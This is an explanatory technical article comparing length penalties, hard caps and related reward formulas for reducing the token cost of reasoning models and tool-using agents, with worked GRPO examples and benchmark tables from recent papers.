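# Length penalties versus hard caps for controlling reasoning and agent cost

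## What reasoning models and agents spend, and where the waste is

Length penalties and hard caps are two ways to limit the cost of language models that reason at length before answering. A length penalty takes a little off the model's reward during training for each extra stretch of text. A hard cap is a fixed limit at which software cuts the model off, in training or in use. Both exist because companies charge for AI by the token (the unit of text that models read and write, roughly a short word or part of one), and reasoning models and the agents built on them often use far more tokens than a task needs.

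### Traces, attempts and advantages

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and then an answer. It generates both one token at a time, with each token depending on everything before it. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes an openly released reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, the prompt asks for the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The trace has no set length and ends when the model writes the closing reasoning tag.

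DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results or coding tasks with tests. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts (usually called "rollouts" in papers), each containing a trace and an answer. A rule rewarded each attempt for a correct answer and for using the tags properly. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the average response grew steadily longer, although the rule did not reward length. DeepSeek capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens. When it doubled the cap late in training, accuracy and length both jumped, which suggests that at least some of the extra text was useful.

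The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores an attempt only against the other attempts at the same question. If the rewards in a group of $G$ attempts are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the tokens of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

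Suppose a model makes four attempts at one problem. A and B are right, in 1,000 and 6,000 tokens, while C and D are wrong, in 2,000 and 10,000. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives A and B an advantage of +1, and C and D −1. B gets the same advantage as A despite being six times as long. A reward for correctness alone would therefore favour a habit of rechecking every answer, even if it corrected only one attempt in a hundred and doubled the length of the other ninety-nine.

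Easy problems are worse. If all four attempts are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches the model nothing, including nothing about which attempt was shortest. (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the mirror-image point about groups in which most attempts are equally wrong.)

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the usual GRPO update biases response length even when the reward ignores length, because it divides each attempt's contribution by its token count. Short right attempts are therefore reinforced more per token than long ones, and long wrong attempts are discouraged less per token than short ones. If one wrong attempt is five times as long as another, each of its tokens receives a fifth of the discouragement. Some of the growth in length that DeepSeek reported may therefore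 be an artefact of the formula. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) judges the effect minor in GRPO, where right and wrong attempts roughly balance, and larger in a variant called GSPO, where it makes responses shorter.

### Measuring overthinking

Overthinking means spending reasoning or steps that do not raise the chance of success. (The opposite fault, dropping a promising line of thought too early, goes by the name of underthinking.) The first systematic study came from Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, who looked for the point in a response where the correct answer first appears. Their measure, outcome efficiency, gives each response the score

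$$e = \frac{\text{tokens up to the first correct answer}}{\text{tokens in the whole response}}$$

or zero if no correct answer appears in it, and then averages the scores over all the problems in a test. Asked for 2 plus 3, the early reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first took 39 tokens and was right, for an efficiency of 4.3%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the same model scored 52.3% and DeepSeek-R1 51.0%. Where a response contained the right answer at all, the first solution had it more than 92% of the time. Both models wrote more rounds of solutions for the easier problems than for the harder ones.

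These figures rely on hindsight, because they count a second solution that confirms the first as waste even though the model had no answer key when it wrote it. A high efficiency score isn't clearly desirable either. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a conventional model that writes one solution and stops, reached 75.4% efficiency on MATH-500 by solving 75.4% of the problems, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 96.4%. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) instead starts from response length on simple queries, which is easier to apply outside maths but requires knowing in advance which queries are simple. Neither measure shows how much text a model could drop without losing accuracy, which has to be tested by shortening the traces.

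In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) at Beihang University and ByteDance measured how early the correct answer first appears in a reasoning trace. They split each trace into steps and divided the number of the first step containing the correct answer by the total number of steps. In one example, the answer appeared after 500 tokens and the model continued for another 452. On MATH-500, more than half of the responses continued past the first correct step in each of three models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DeepScaleR (the same model with further training) and the stronger Qwen3-8B. Neither the extra training nor the stronger model helped much.

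Their remedy, SAGE, searches for shorter traces to which the model already assigns high probability. At each step it samples several possible continuations, keeps those with the highest average log-probability per token over the whole trace so far, and accepts the first one that ends the trace. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 92% right with SAGE, using 2,655 tokens on average, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens under ordinary sampling. The test had a limit of about 10,000 tokens, which itself favours shorter traces. Huang and colleagues then put two SAGE attempts into each training group of eight, without changing the reward. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per response.

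| Model and benchmark | Before training | Plain GRPO | GRPO with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 83.2%, 4,882 | 83.6%, 3,907 | 84.8%, 2,915 |
| DeepScaleR, MATH-500 | 86.0%, 3,805 | 87.6%, 3,482 | 88.8%, 3,117 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 91.6%, 3,871 | 92.0%, 3,219 | 93.0%, 2,141 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 94.4%, 5,640 | 93.6%, 4,470 | 95.0%, 3,015 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 20.9%, 11,669 | 24.1%, 8,263 | 26.5%, 7,479 |
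| DeepScaleR, AIME 2025 | 25.4%, 9,310 | 27.4%, 8,185 | 27.2%, 7,704 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 37.1%, 12,540 | 38.4%, 10,123 | 38.0%, 6,583 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.3%, 18,342 | 66.6%, 13,981 | 66.6%, 10,052 |

Plain GRPO is the fair comparison because it used the same data and the same number of steps. SAGE used between 6% and 35% fewer tokens than plain GRPO, and accuracy either rose or barely changed. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so differences of under a point there mean little.) The results were more mixed for the strongest model, Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy fell from 46.6% to 45.4% on OlympiadBench, another competition set. A GSPO version of SAGE halved its AIME 2025 length to 9,183 tokens, with accuracy at 66.0%, 1.3 points below the untrained model. Still, this seems like good evidence that a large part of the trace can be removed when small models do maths.

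Plain GRPO also shortened every model's responses, even though its reward had no length term. This is probably because Huang and colleagues capped each training attempt at 9,216 tokens, with 1,024 for the question and 8,192 for the response. Before training, Qwen3-8B's average response on AIME 2025 was more than twice that response limit. Any attempt that reached the limit before giving an answer would have earned no reward, so the limit probably acted as a hard cap even in the "plain" runs.

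### The agent loop

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as those for opening files, running programs or searching the web. On each turn, the model reads the history so far and writes some reasoning and a tool call. The surrounding software then runs the tool and appends the result to the history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent, and InfoQ (2026) reports, based on that article, that the data sent to the model grows quadratically over a conversation.

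The reason is that the model rereads its whole history on every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the first turn reads 2,000, the second 4,000, and $T$ turns read

$$2{,}000 \times \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

tokens altogether. That comes to 420,000 for 20 turns and 1.64 million for 40. Twice the turns means 3.9 times the reading.

Prompt caching reduces this effect, because the provider stores its processing of text the model has already read and charges less for reading it again. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a standard rate for these repeat reads of 0.1 times the normal input price, falling to 0.05 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 for Claude Fable 5.1, and a price of 1.25 times normal for writing new text to a five-minute cache. At the standard rate, the 40-turn run in the example costs as much as 256,000 ordinary input tokens and the 20-turn run as much as 88,000, a ratio of 2.9. At the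 lowest rate, the ratio is 2.3. Caching makes long runs much cheaper and brings their cost closer to proportional to the number of turns, but doubling the turns still more than doubles the cost.

Real runs behave similarly. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) recomputed the cost of 600 published coding runs by two open-weight models and found that cost grew as the number of turns to the power 1.23, so doubling the turns multiplied the cost by about 2.3. In their simulation, the cache served 98.6% of input tokens, and ignoring it would have overstated the cost about sevenfold. The number of turns explained 84% of the variance in log cost, while the average size of a tool result explained 4%. The 84% is partly a result of arithmetic, because cost is a sum over turns, and it doesn't show that an agent could have skipped any of them.

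Better evidence of waste comes from repeated runs of the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Within a task, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then stopped improving. The expensive runs contained many more repeat views and edits of the same file. Agents also apparently failed to give up on problems they couldn't solve. They used more tokens on problems that every model failed than on those that every model solved, with a difference of under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2.

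Some of the spread in cost is luck. In the same study, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and up to 30 times as much at the extreme. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured a typical 1.34-fold spread when the task description stayed the same. Any fixed limit has to allow for this variation, or it will cut off runs that were merely unlucky.

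Unnecessary steps are easier to identify on a simple task than on a hard software problem. *What 50,000 Runs of a 5-Line Eval Taught Us* (VS Code, 2026) covers 50,974 runs of 30 models on one instruction in Microsoft's code editor: add HELLO to HELLO.txt. The workspace is empty, the prompt includes that fact, and a single call to the file-creation tool completes the task in about 50 output tokens. All the models usually passed. One model made only that call in every passing run, two others did so in a little over 70% of theirs, and five never did. One model listed the contents of the empty folder in 96% of its runs. Average output ranged from 55 to 3,676 tokens per run, and the model with the highest average was a "mini" one, so model size did not reliably predict output length.

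Some models wasted tokens without wasting tool calls, and others did the reverse. The model that VS Code labels B took the one-call route in 73% of passing runs yet averaged more than 400 output tokens, while Model-Y never took it and stayed under 150. A token penalty would mostly affect the first model, and a tool-call penalty the second. The task is an extreme case. VS Code notes that planning and exploration can prevent expensive mistakes on long tasks, and that the useful skill is telling a one-step task from a 30-step one.

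### The interventions

A length penalty is a term in the training reward that falls gradually as the trace grows. In the simplest version, the reward is $r_i = c_i - \lambda L_i$, where $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $L_i$ is the length in tokens, and $\lambda$ is the amount subtracted per token. A step penalty counts an agent's turns or tool calls instead of tokens.

A training cap is a fixed limit. The software cuts off any attempt that exceeds it, and that attempt normally earns no reward. Some papers also call this a length penalty. With masking, the trainer leaves cut-off attempts out of the update, so they count neither for nor against the model.

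This table shows the advantages of the four earlier attempts with a penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens on both right and wrong attempts, and with a cap at 5,000 tokens. The advantages in the last column are calculated over only the two attempts that finished.

| Attempt | Correctness only | Length penalty | Training cap | Cap with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, 1,000 tokens | +1.00 | +1.17 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
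| B: right, 6,000 tokens | +1.00 | +0.75 | −0.58 | left out |
| C: wrong, 2,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.62 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| D: wrong, 10,000 tokens | −1.00 | −1.30 | −0.58 | left out |

At this penalty rate, the length penalty still reinforces attempt B, but less than A. The cap discourages B as strongly as the two wrong attempts, because the software stopped it 1,000 tokens before it would have finished and the trainer never received the right answer.

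A run-time cap requires no training. The software running the model stops it when it reaches a fixed limit on tokens, turns, tool calls, money or time. The cap leaves the model's learned behavior unchanged, but it keeps every run within the limit, which a training penalty cannot guarantee.

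## The case for penalising length during training

Supporters of length penalties point out that nobody knows in advance how much reasoning a problem needs. A single limit for every problem will be too loose for a simple sum or too tight for a competition question. The same length penalty can apply to both, and the model learns during training when extra text improves its answers enough to outweigh the penalty. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, describe the goal as a model that answers easy questions in a few hundred tokens and spends thousands on the hard ones that need them.

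The argument is easiest to state for a flat charge. Suppose a model that writes $L$ tokens on a problem has a chance $p(L)$ of getting it right. If each token costs $\lambda$, the expected reward is $p(L) - \lambda L$, and another $\Delta L$ tokens are worth writing when

$$\Delta p > \lambda\,\Delta L$$

With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, a 2,000-token recheck increases expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. Training with this penalty should preserve a recheck that corrects one answer in five and remove one that corrects one in a hundred.

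### Three formulas and four attempts

The flat penalty is the term $\lambda L_i$ in the reward $r_i = c_i - \lambda L_i$ from the previous section. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) writes it as $\alpha L/L_{\max}$, where $\alpha$ is the penalty for a response of the maximum length, and recommends a small $\alpha$ so that correctness still dominates.

The reward for Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, instead compares each attempt with the shortest and longest in its group:

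$$b_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\text{shortest}}}{L_{\text{longest}} - L_{\text{shortest}}}$$

A right answer receives its normal reward plus $b_i$ multiplied by a weight. A wrong answer receives $b_i$ only when $b_i$ is negative, so a quick wrong guess earns no bonus.

Arora and Zanette charge right answers only:

$$R_i = c_i\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\bigr)$$

Here $z_i$ is the attempt's length minus the mean length of the correct attempts at that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those lengths. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps $z_i$ to a value between 0 and 1. As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, a correct answer of any length scores higher than any wrong one.

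The table shows four attempts at one problem scored under each formula, with a flat penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, a Kimi weight of 1 and $\alpha = 0.2$. Each cell gives the reward followed by the GRPO advantage.

| Attempt | Correctness only | Flat charge | Kimi k1.5 | Arora and Zanette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1.00, +0.58 | 0.90, +0.90 | 1.50, +1.07 | 0.95, +0.71 |
| Right, 6,000 tokens | 1.00, +0.58 | 0.70, +0.56 | 1.10, +0.53 | 0.90, +0.57 |
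| Right, 10,000 tokens | 1.00, +0.58 | 0.50, +0.22 | 0.70, 0.00 | 0.85, +0.44 |
| Wrong, 12,000 tokens | 0.00, −1.73 | −0.60, −1.68 | −0.50, −1.60 | 0.00, −1.72 |

All three formulas favour the short right answer without discouraging the long one, whereas a cap below 10,000 tokens would have scored the third attempt as a failure. The margin is thin, though, since doubling the flat penalty to 0.1 per 1,000 tokens reduces the third attempt's advantage to zero, and any higher penalty makes training discourage a right answer.

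The Kimi bonus falls by 1 over a spread of 10,000 tokens, so it gives the same advantages as a flat penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens. In a group whose lengths differ by only 1,000 tokens, the same weight would make the penalty per token ten times as steep. Arora and Zanette's formula also adjusts to the spread of lengths, an adjustment they intend as protection for hard problems, where all the traces are long. As a result, neither formula sets a constant penalty per token, and the rule about when extra tokens are worthwhile holds exactly only for the flat penalty.

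Arora and Zanette prove that a model that maximises their reward is also perfectly accurate. The proof assumes that the model's response to each problem can be optimised independently and that a correct response is available for each problem. The result then follows almost immediately, because correct answers always score higher than wrong ones. In real models, behaviour learned on one problem affects responses to others, so experiments provide more useful evidence.

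They trained two of DeepSeek's small distilled models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 maths problems for 100 steps. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the 7B model's responses on MATH-500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by one point. With $\alpha = 0.2$, its AIME 2024 responses fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by two points. Compared with the same training at $\alpha = 0$, the penalty at 0.2 reduced token use by 77% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and by 22% on AIME. Supporters of length penalties would predict much larger savings on easy problems than on hard ones, as happened here. At $\alpha = 0.4$ accuracy dropped further, probably because length fell faster than the model could adapt.

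### A price that is too high

In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a flat length penalty that went badly wrong. They took Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter Meta model already fine-tuned on worked solutions to grade-school problems, and trained it using GRPO with a penalty of 0.005 per token. At that rate, a correct 200-token answer gets zero reward, the same as an empty wrong answer.

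The table gives accuracy, average tokens, and accuracy minus the charge. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with awkward numbers, and MultiArith and SVAMP are easier sets of word problems.

| Benchmark | Before training | Step 30 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9%, 78.4, 0.147 | 41.6%, 48.2, 0.175 | 35.6%, 29.4, 0.209 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3%, 97.3, −0.334 | 12.2%, 59.7, −0.177 | 8.1%, 39.5, −0.117 |
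| MultiArith | 97.8%, 41.3, 0.772 | 92.2%, 27.7, 0.784 | 83.9%, 17.7, 0.751 |
| SVAMP | 64.3%, 40.1, 0.443 | 60.7%, 25.7, 0.479 | 54.3%, 16.6, 0.460 |

By step 50, Xie and colleagues' model had lost 18.3 points of accuracy on GSM8K, a third of its starting accuracy, and used 49 fewer tokens. Its net score rose by 0.06, so in that sense the training worked. With a penalty below about 0.0037 per token, the net score would have fallen instead.

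Xie and colleagues conclude that a length penalty on written reasoning is not enough. Their run seems better evidence about the penalty size they used than about length penalties in general. They report only one size, and a 78-token trace has little waste to cut, unlike the traces of several thousand tokens that reasoning models write.

The results on the two easier sets fit this view less well. Net scores there rose until step 30 and then fell, so by step 50 the model was writing too little, even with length penalised at this rate. The differences are small, but they suggest that the model learned a general habit of brevity instead of finding the right length for each kind of problem.

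### When group scoring cancels the price

A small length penalty can fail too, because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose the fourth attempt in the earlier example had also been right, so that the rewards differed only because of length. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the four attempts would get advantages of +1.43, +0.39, −0.65 and −1.17 whether the penalty was 0.05 per 1,000 tokens or a hundredth of that. The two longest answers, though right, would be discouraged as mistakes normally are.

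Arora and Zanette noticed this and left out the division. When they put it back, length fell quickly and accuracy fell with it. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the same cancellation. To avoid it, they use DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips any group in which all the attempts are right or all are wrong. The length penalty then applies only in groups where the attempts also differ in correctness. But the skipped groups include the easiest problems, where the waste is probably greatest, so any reduction in length there has to carry over from harder problems.

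Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, show how badly a length penalty can damage accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, for 1,200 steps with 16 attempts per problem. One run used standard GRPO with a flat penalty of about 0.037 per 1,000 tokens, or 0.3 for a response of 8,192 tokens. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 using 5,553 tokens per response. At step 400 it scored 86.8% using 3,279, which looks like a reasonable trade-off. By step 1,200 it had fallen to 68.0% using 561 tokens, and it solved none of the AIME 2025 problems.

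This failure differs from the Llama one. The length penalty was modest, but training shortened outputs more than the penalty justified. Accuracy minus the penalty on MATH-500 rose from about 0.68 to 0.75 and then fell to 0.66, so the final model was worse even on its own reward.

### Sparing wrong answers

One common fix is to penalise length only in correct answers, but *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* also penalises it in wrong ones, so that the model doesn't waste tokens on problems beyond its ability. Without that penalty, if all 16 answers in a group are long and wrong, they get the same reward, and training gives the model no incentive to shorten them.

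One reason to apply the length penalty only to correct answers is that the expected penalty is then proportional to the model's chance of success. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.18 on a problem the model solves 90% of the time, but by only 0.02 on one it solves 10% of the time. Long answers to hard problems are therefore penalised less, without anyone having to identify which problems are hard.

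Lee and colleagues add an argument about stability. When every attempt in a group is wrong and wrong answers pay for length, length is again the only difference between the rewards, and GRPO magnifies it to full size. (They write that the advantage diverges to infinity as the lengths converge. In fact it is always +1 and −1 for two attempts, and can't exceed 3.9 for 16. The problem is that it doesn't shrink.)

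Their evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. They report either a separate penalty on wrong answers or a uniform penalty for four runs. All four collapsed, including one whose penalty was 30 times smaller than the bonus for short right answers. But the printed formula for three of those runs penalises *short* wrong answers the most, which should make wrong answers longer. Either the formula is misprinted or something else caused the collapse. The uniform penalty described above is clearer evidence.

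Exempting wrong answers from the penalty was not enough either. Lee and colleagues ran the same correct-only reward twice with different random seeds. One run ended at 84.4% on MATH-500 with 2,255 tokens, and the other at 59.6% with 591. Even the more accurate run fell from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench. These losses are unsurprising, because the same magnification occurs in groups where every attempt is right. Such groups are probably also more common than entirely wrong ones. At a success rate of 20%, 2.8% of groups of 16 would be entirely wrong, while at 88.8%, the model's starting accuracy on MATH-500, 15% would be entirely right.

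The full method, ACOER, adds two controls to the correct-only reward. It measures each response against a budget of 0.85 times the recent average length of right answers, with a floor of 512 tokens. It also adjusts the weight on brevity, which starts low, at 0.02. The weight rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and falls by 5% when accuracy drops by more than two points over a 100-step window.

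| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO, correctness only | ACOER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 4,091 | 88.4%, 2,134 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4%, 7,958 | 77.6%, 6,277 | 78.1%, 3,509 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0%, 13,298 | 33.3%, 11,836 | 36.7%, 8,922 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3%, 9,579 | 56.2%, 7,982 | 55.3%, 5,177 |

Lee and colleagues also split MATH-500 by difficulty. On the easiest of its five levels, ACOER cut length by 79%, from 2,814 tokens to 603, and accuracy stayed at 97.7%. On the hardest, it cut length by 53%, from 8,404 to 3,986, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. So the model learned to use more tokens on harder problems, but it still shortened its answers too much on the hardest ones.

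These results are good for a small model, but they come from a single training run. One of two otherwise identical correct-only runs collapsed, so one successful run is not much evidence that ACOER prevents collapse.

### Scaling the charge to the problem

Another approach varies the length penalty by problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the Adaptive Length Penalty, which estimates difficulty from the share of attempts that succeed. The penalty is close to its full strength on problems the model nearly always solves and small on those it rarely solves. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) covers a cruder version, GRPO-λ, which penalises length only in the groups with the highest success rates. The aim is again stability, because penalising every group tends to cause an early collapse in accuracy.

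Both methods rely on success rate as a guide to how much reasoning a problem needs, but it is a rough guide. A model might fail a short problem because it lacks a necessary fact, yet reliably complete a calculation that takes thousands of tokens.

*ShorterBetter* (2025) avoids estimating difficulty and looks at the attempts themselves. It takes the shortest right attempt in the group as the target, which it calls the Sample Optimal Length, and charges each attempt for its distance from that target:

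$$r_i = \alpha c_i - \beta\,\lvert L_{\text{target}} - L_i \rvert$$

In the four-attempt example, the target is 2,000 tokens, and the other three attempts are penalised for being 4,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens too long. A 500-token guess would also be penalised, for being 1,500 tokens too short, which removes some of the incentive to answer without thinking. But one lucky attempt can set the target for the whole group. If the model guessed correctly in 300 tokens, training would penalise a sound 2,000-token derivation for being too long.

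Chang and colleagues tested a 7B model evidently trained this way. It used 57% fewer tokens than the original model across five maths sets. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 82.6% on MATH-500 and from 36.2% to 31.6% on Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths questions, but rose from 37.7% to 45.4% on AIME 2024.

The AIME gain probably comes from the model learning to finish within a tight token limit, not from better reasoning. Chang and colleagues stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, which is too short for the original model on AIME. When Li, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed 32,768 tokens in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the same original model scored 52.3%.

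### Adjusting the price during training

All of these methods require someone to choose the strength of the penalty, and Arora and Zanette acknowledge that their $\alpha$ doesn't target a particular length. In *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the trainer instead chooses an average length, and an update rule finds the penalty strength.

The method treats training as a constrained problem, in which the model should maximise correctness subject to an average length no greater than a target $L_t$. The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier, which is a price on breaking the constraint. After each update to the model, LEASH updates the price:

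$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\text{average length}}{L_t} - 1\right)$$

It also keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. $\lambda$ rises if responses are too long on average and falls if they are short enough. With a target of 4,000 tokens and a step size $\eta$ of 0.005, the four example attempts, which average 7,500 tokens, would raise $\lambda$ from 0.1 to about 0.104.

The reward for an attempt is +1 if it is correct or −1 if it is wrong, minus $\lambda \max(0, L/L_t - 1)$, clipped to between −1 and +1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the three correct attempts earn 1, 0.95 and 0.85. Correct answers under the target length receive no penalty, so the model gains nothing by shortening them further. Wrong answers already earn the minimum of −1, so the length penalty doesn't lower their reward.

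Li, Ma and colleagues compared this with the same reward with a constant length penalty. The table shows averages across four competition maths sets. The 4B model is Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a stronger reasoning model than the 1.5B one.

| Model and target | Before training | Constant price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 4,000 | 33.1%, 15,727 | 31.5%, 6,635 | 33.9%, 5,873 |
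| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 | 73.5%, 15,953 | 74.6%, 14,428 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 | 69.9%, 12,072 | 70.1%, 12,042 |

In the first two rows, the adjusted penalty gave higher accuracy with fewer tokens. In the third, the two methods were indistinguishable, and both lost more than five points of accuracy. The rule finds a penalty that enforces the target, but it doesn't test whether the target is sensible. Each comparison used only one constant penalty, so a better constant might have done as well.

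The models exceeded their targets on these tests, averaging 5,873 tokens for a target of 4,000 and 12,042 for a target of 8,000. This is partly by design, since the constraint applies to the average over the training problems, and the tests are probably harder. The constraint doesn't guarantee a maximum length, so anyone who needs one has to use another method.

### Charging only for text that adds nothing

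Every penalty discussed so far gives one score to the whole response. A long correct answer may contain a crucial idea followed by four rounds of rechecking, and the penalty discourages both equally. It also rewards any padding in a short correct answer. The most recent methods try to identify which parts are wasteful.

SWAP, the method of Li, Li and colleagues, splits the trace into steps of about 350 tokens. After each step it measures the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A step that raises this probability has made progress. The target length is the median length of the right attempts, and a longer response incurs a total penalty of

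$$P = \lambda\,\frac{L - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}$$

SWAP divides $P$ among the steps, giving step $k$ a share proportional to $\exp(-g_k/\tau)$, where $g_k$ is the step's gain in log-probability and $\tau$ controls how sharply the shares differ. In the earlier example the median is 6,000 tokens, so with $\lambda = 1$ the 10,000-token attempt would receive a penalty of 0.67, mostly on the steps that made little progress. SWAP also rewards progress directly, and applies these step scores only to correct answers.

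Li, Li and colleagues trained several variants of the method on the 1.5B DeepSeek model. The averages cover five maths sets.

| Variant | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7% | 9,775 | 26.7%, 12,571 |
| Progress reward, no penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 | 32.5%, 8,027 |
| Same fixed charge for every step | 49.1% | 2,250 | 25.2%, 3,264 |
| Penalty $P$ spread evenly | 53.4% | 4,676 | 32.9%, 6,568 |
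| Penalty on the whole response only | 48.6% | 4,251 | 29.8%, 6,287 |
| SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 | 33.9%, 4,915 |

The fixed penalty per step saved the most tokens, but it left AIME accuracy 8.7 points below SWAP's. It penalises every step, whether or not the response is unusually long for that problem. SWAP gained 5.7 points of accuracy, but most of that did not come from its penalty, since the variant without one gained 4.8. Still, directing the penalty at low-progress steps used 25% fewer tokens than spreading it evenly, at the same average accuracy.

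Progress towards the known answer is an imperfect measure of a reasoning step's usefulness. Trying an approach and finding that it fails may not raise the probability of the right answer, yet a difficult proof might depend on it. Li, Li and colleagues found that accuracy on AIME fell sharply once they raised the weight on the step scores above about 0.4, which fits this concern.

*Overthinking Reduction with Decoupled Rewards and Curriculum Scheduling* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces DECS, which instead splits the reasoning trace at a single point. It treats everything up to where the reasoning first justifies the correct answer as necessary. A small model trained on a larger model's judgements finds that point. Tokens before it, and those in the final answer, receive a reward of 1.1, so false starts on the way to the first solution are not penalised for length. Tokens after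 it receive 1 minus a length penalty.

DECS also limits the number of easy problems that receive this penalty early in training, when the text after the first solution still contains many of the uncertain, exploratory tokens that the model needs elsewhere. Removing this schedule lowered average accuracy by 1.47 points, and removing the separate rewards made responses 1,111 tokens longer. Across seven benchmarks, DECS cut token use by more than half while slightly improving accuracy.

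Chang and colleagues' method, APR, similarly divides the reasoning trace at the first complete answer, and it gives the best evidence that the text after that point is mostly waste. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model's first complete answer matched its final answer 95.8% of the time. Yet text after the first answer made up 39.8% of the trace for correct responses and 42.5% for incorrect ones.

APR penalises correct answers only for that tail, at 0.0002 per token for the 1.5B model. An average tail of 1,400 tokens lowers the reward by 0.28, so rechecking would have to raise the chance of success from, say, 50% to 69% to be worthwhile. Rechecks change the answer only about 4% of the time, so they can't produce a gain that large. The argument for penalising length is most convincing here, because the penalty applies to text whose benefit has been measured.

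Under the 8,192-token limit, APR's 7B model averaged 61.6% accuracy over the five sets with 2,137 tokens. ShorterBetter's model scored 56.7% with 2,105 tokens, and Arora and Zanette's scored 59.2% with 4,041. The three had different training data and schedules, so the formula may not explain all of the gap. The most accurate 7B model in the comparison was DLER, which was trained with a fixed truncation length and scored 64.6% with 2,196 tokens.

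## The case for cutting training attempts off at a fixed length

DLER, the most accurate 7B model in Chang and colleagues' comparison, was trained without a length penalty. A correct answer within 4,000 tokens earned a reward of 1, and everything else earned 0, including answers that would have been right a few hundred tokens later. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier training with caps lost accuracy because of faults in the training algorithm, and that the simplest rule, a fixed cutoff, works well once those faults are fixed.

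A cap is appealing partly because it has only one setting, in units anyone can understand. A length penalty needs a rate, and several runs in the previous section failed because the rate was too high or because GRPO magnified it.

A cap is also harder to game. Below the limit, a shorter answer earns nothing extra, so once every attempt at a problem is right and within the cap, the rewards are equal and the pressure to shorten stops. The flat penalty in Lee and colleagues' run kept favoring shorter answers at that point, until accuracy collapsed. The exception is a problem that the model can't finish within the cap, where a quick guess has a better expected reward than careful work.

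Caps also reduce the compute used in training itself, because the software stops generating at the limit, whereas it can only apply a length penalty after the answer ends. The four attempts in the previous section were right answers of 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens and a wrong one of 12,000. A cap of 8,000 tokens reduces the text generated from 30,000 tokens to 24,000. It also shortens the wait for the slowest attempt by a third, which matters when the trainer can't update the model until the whole batch is done.

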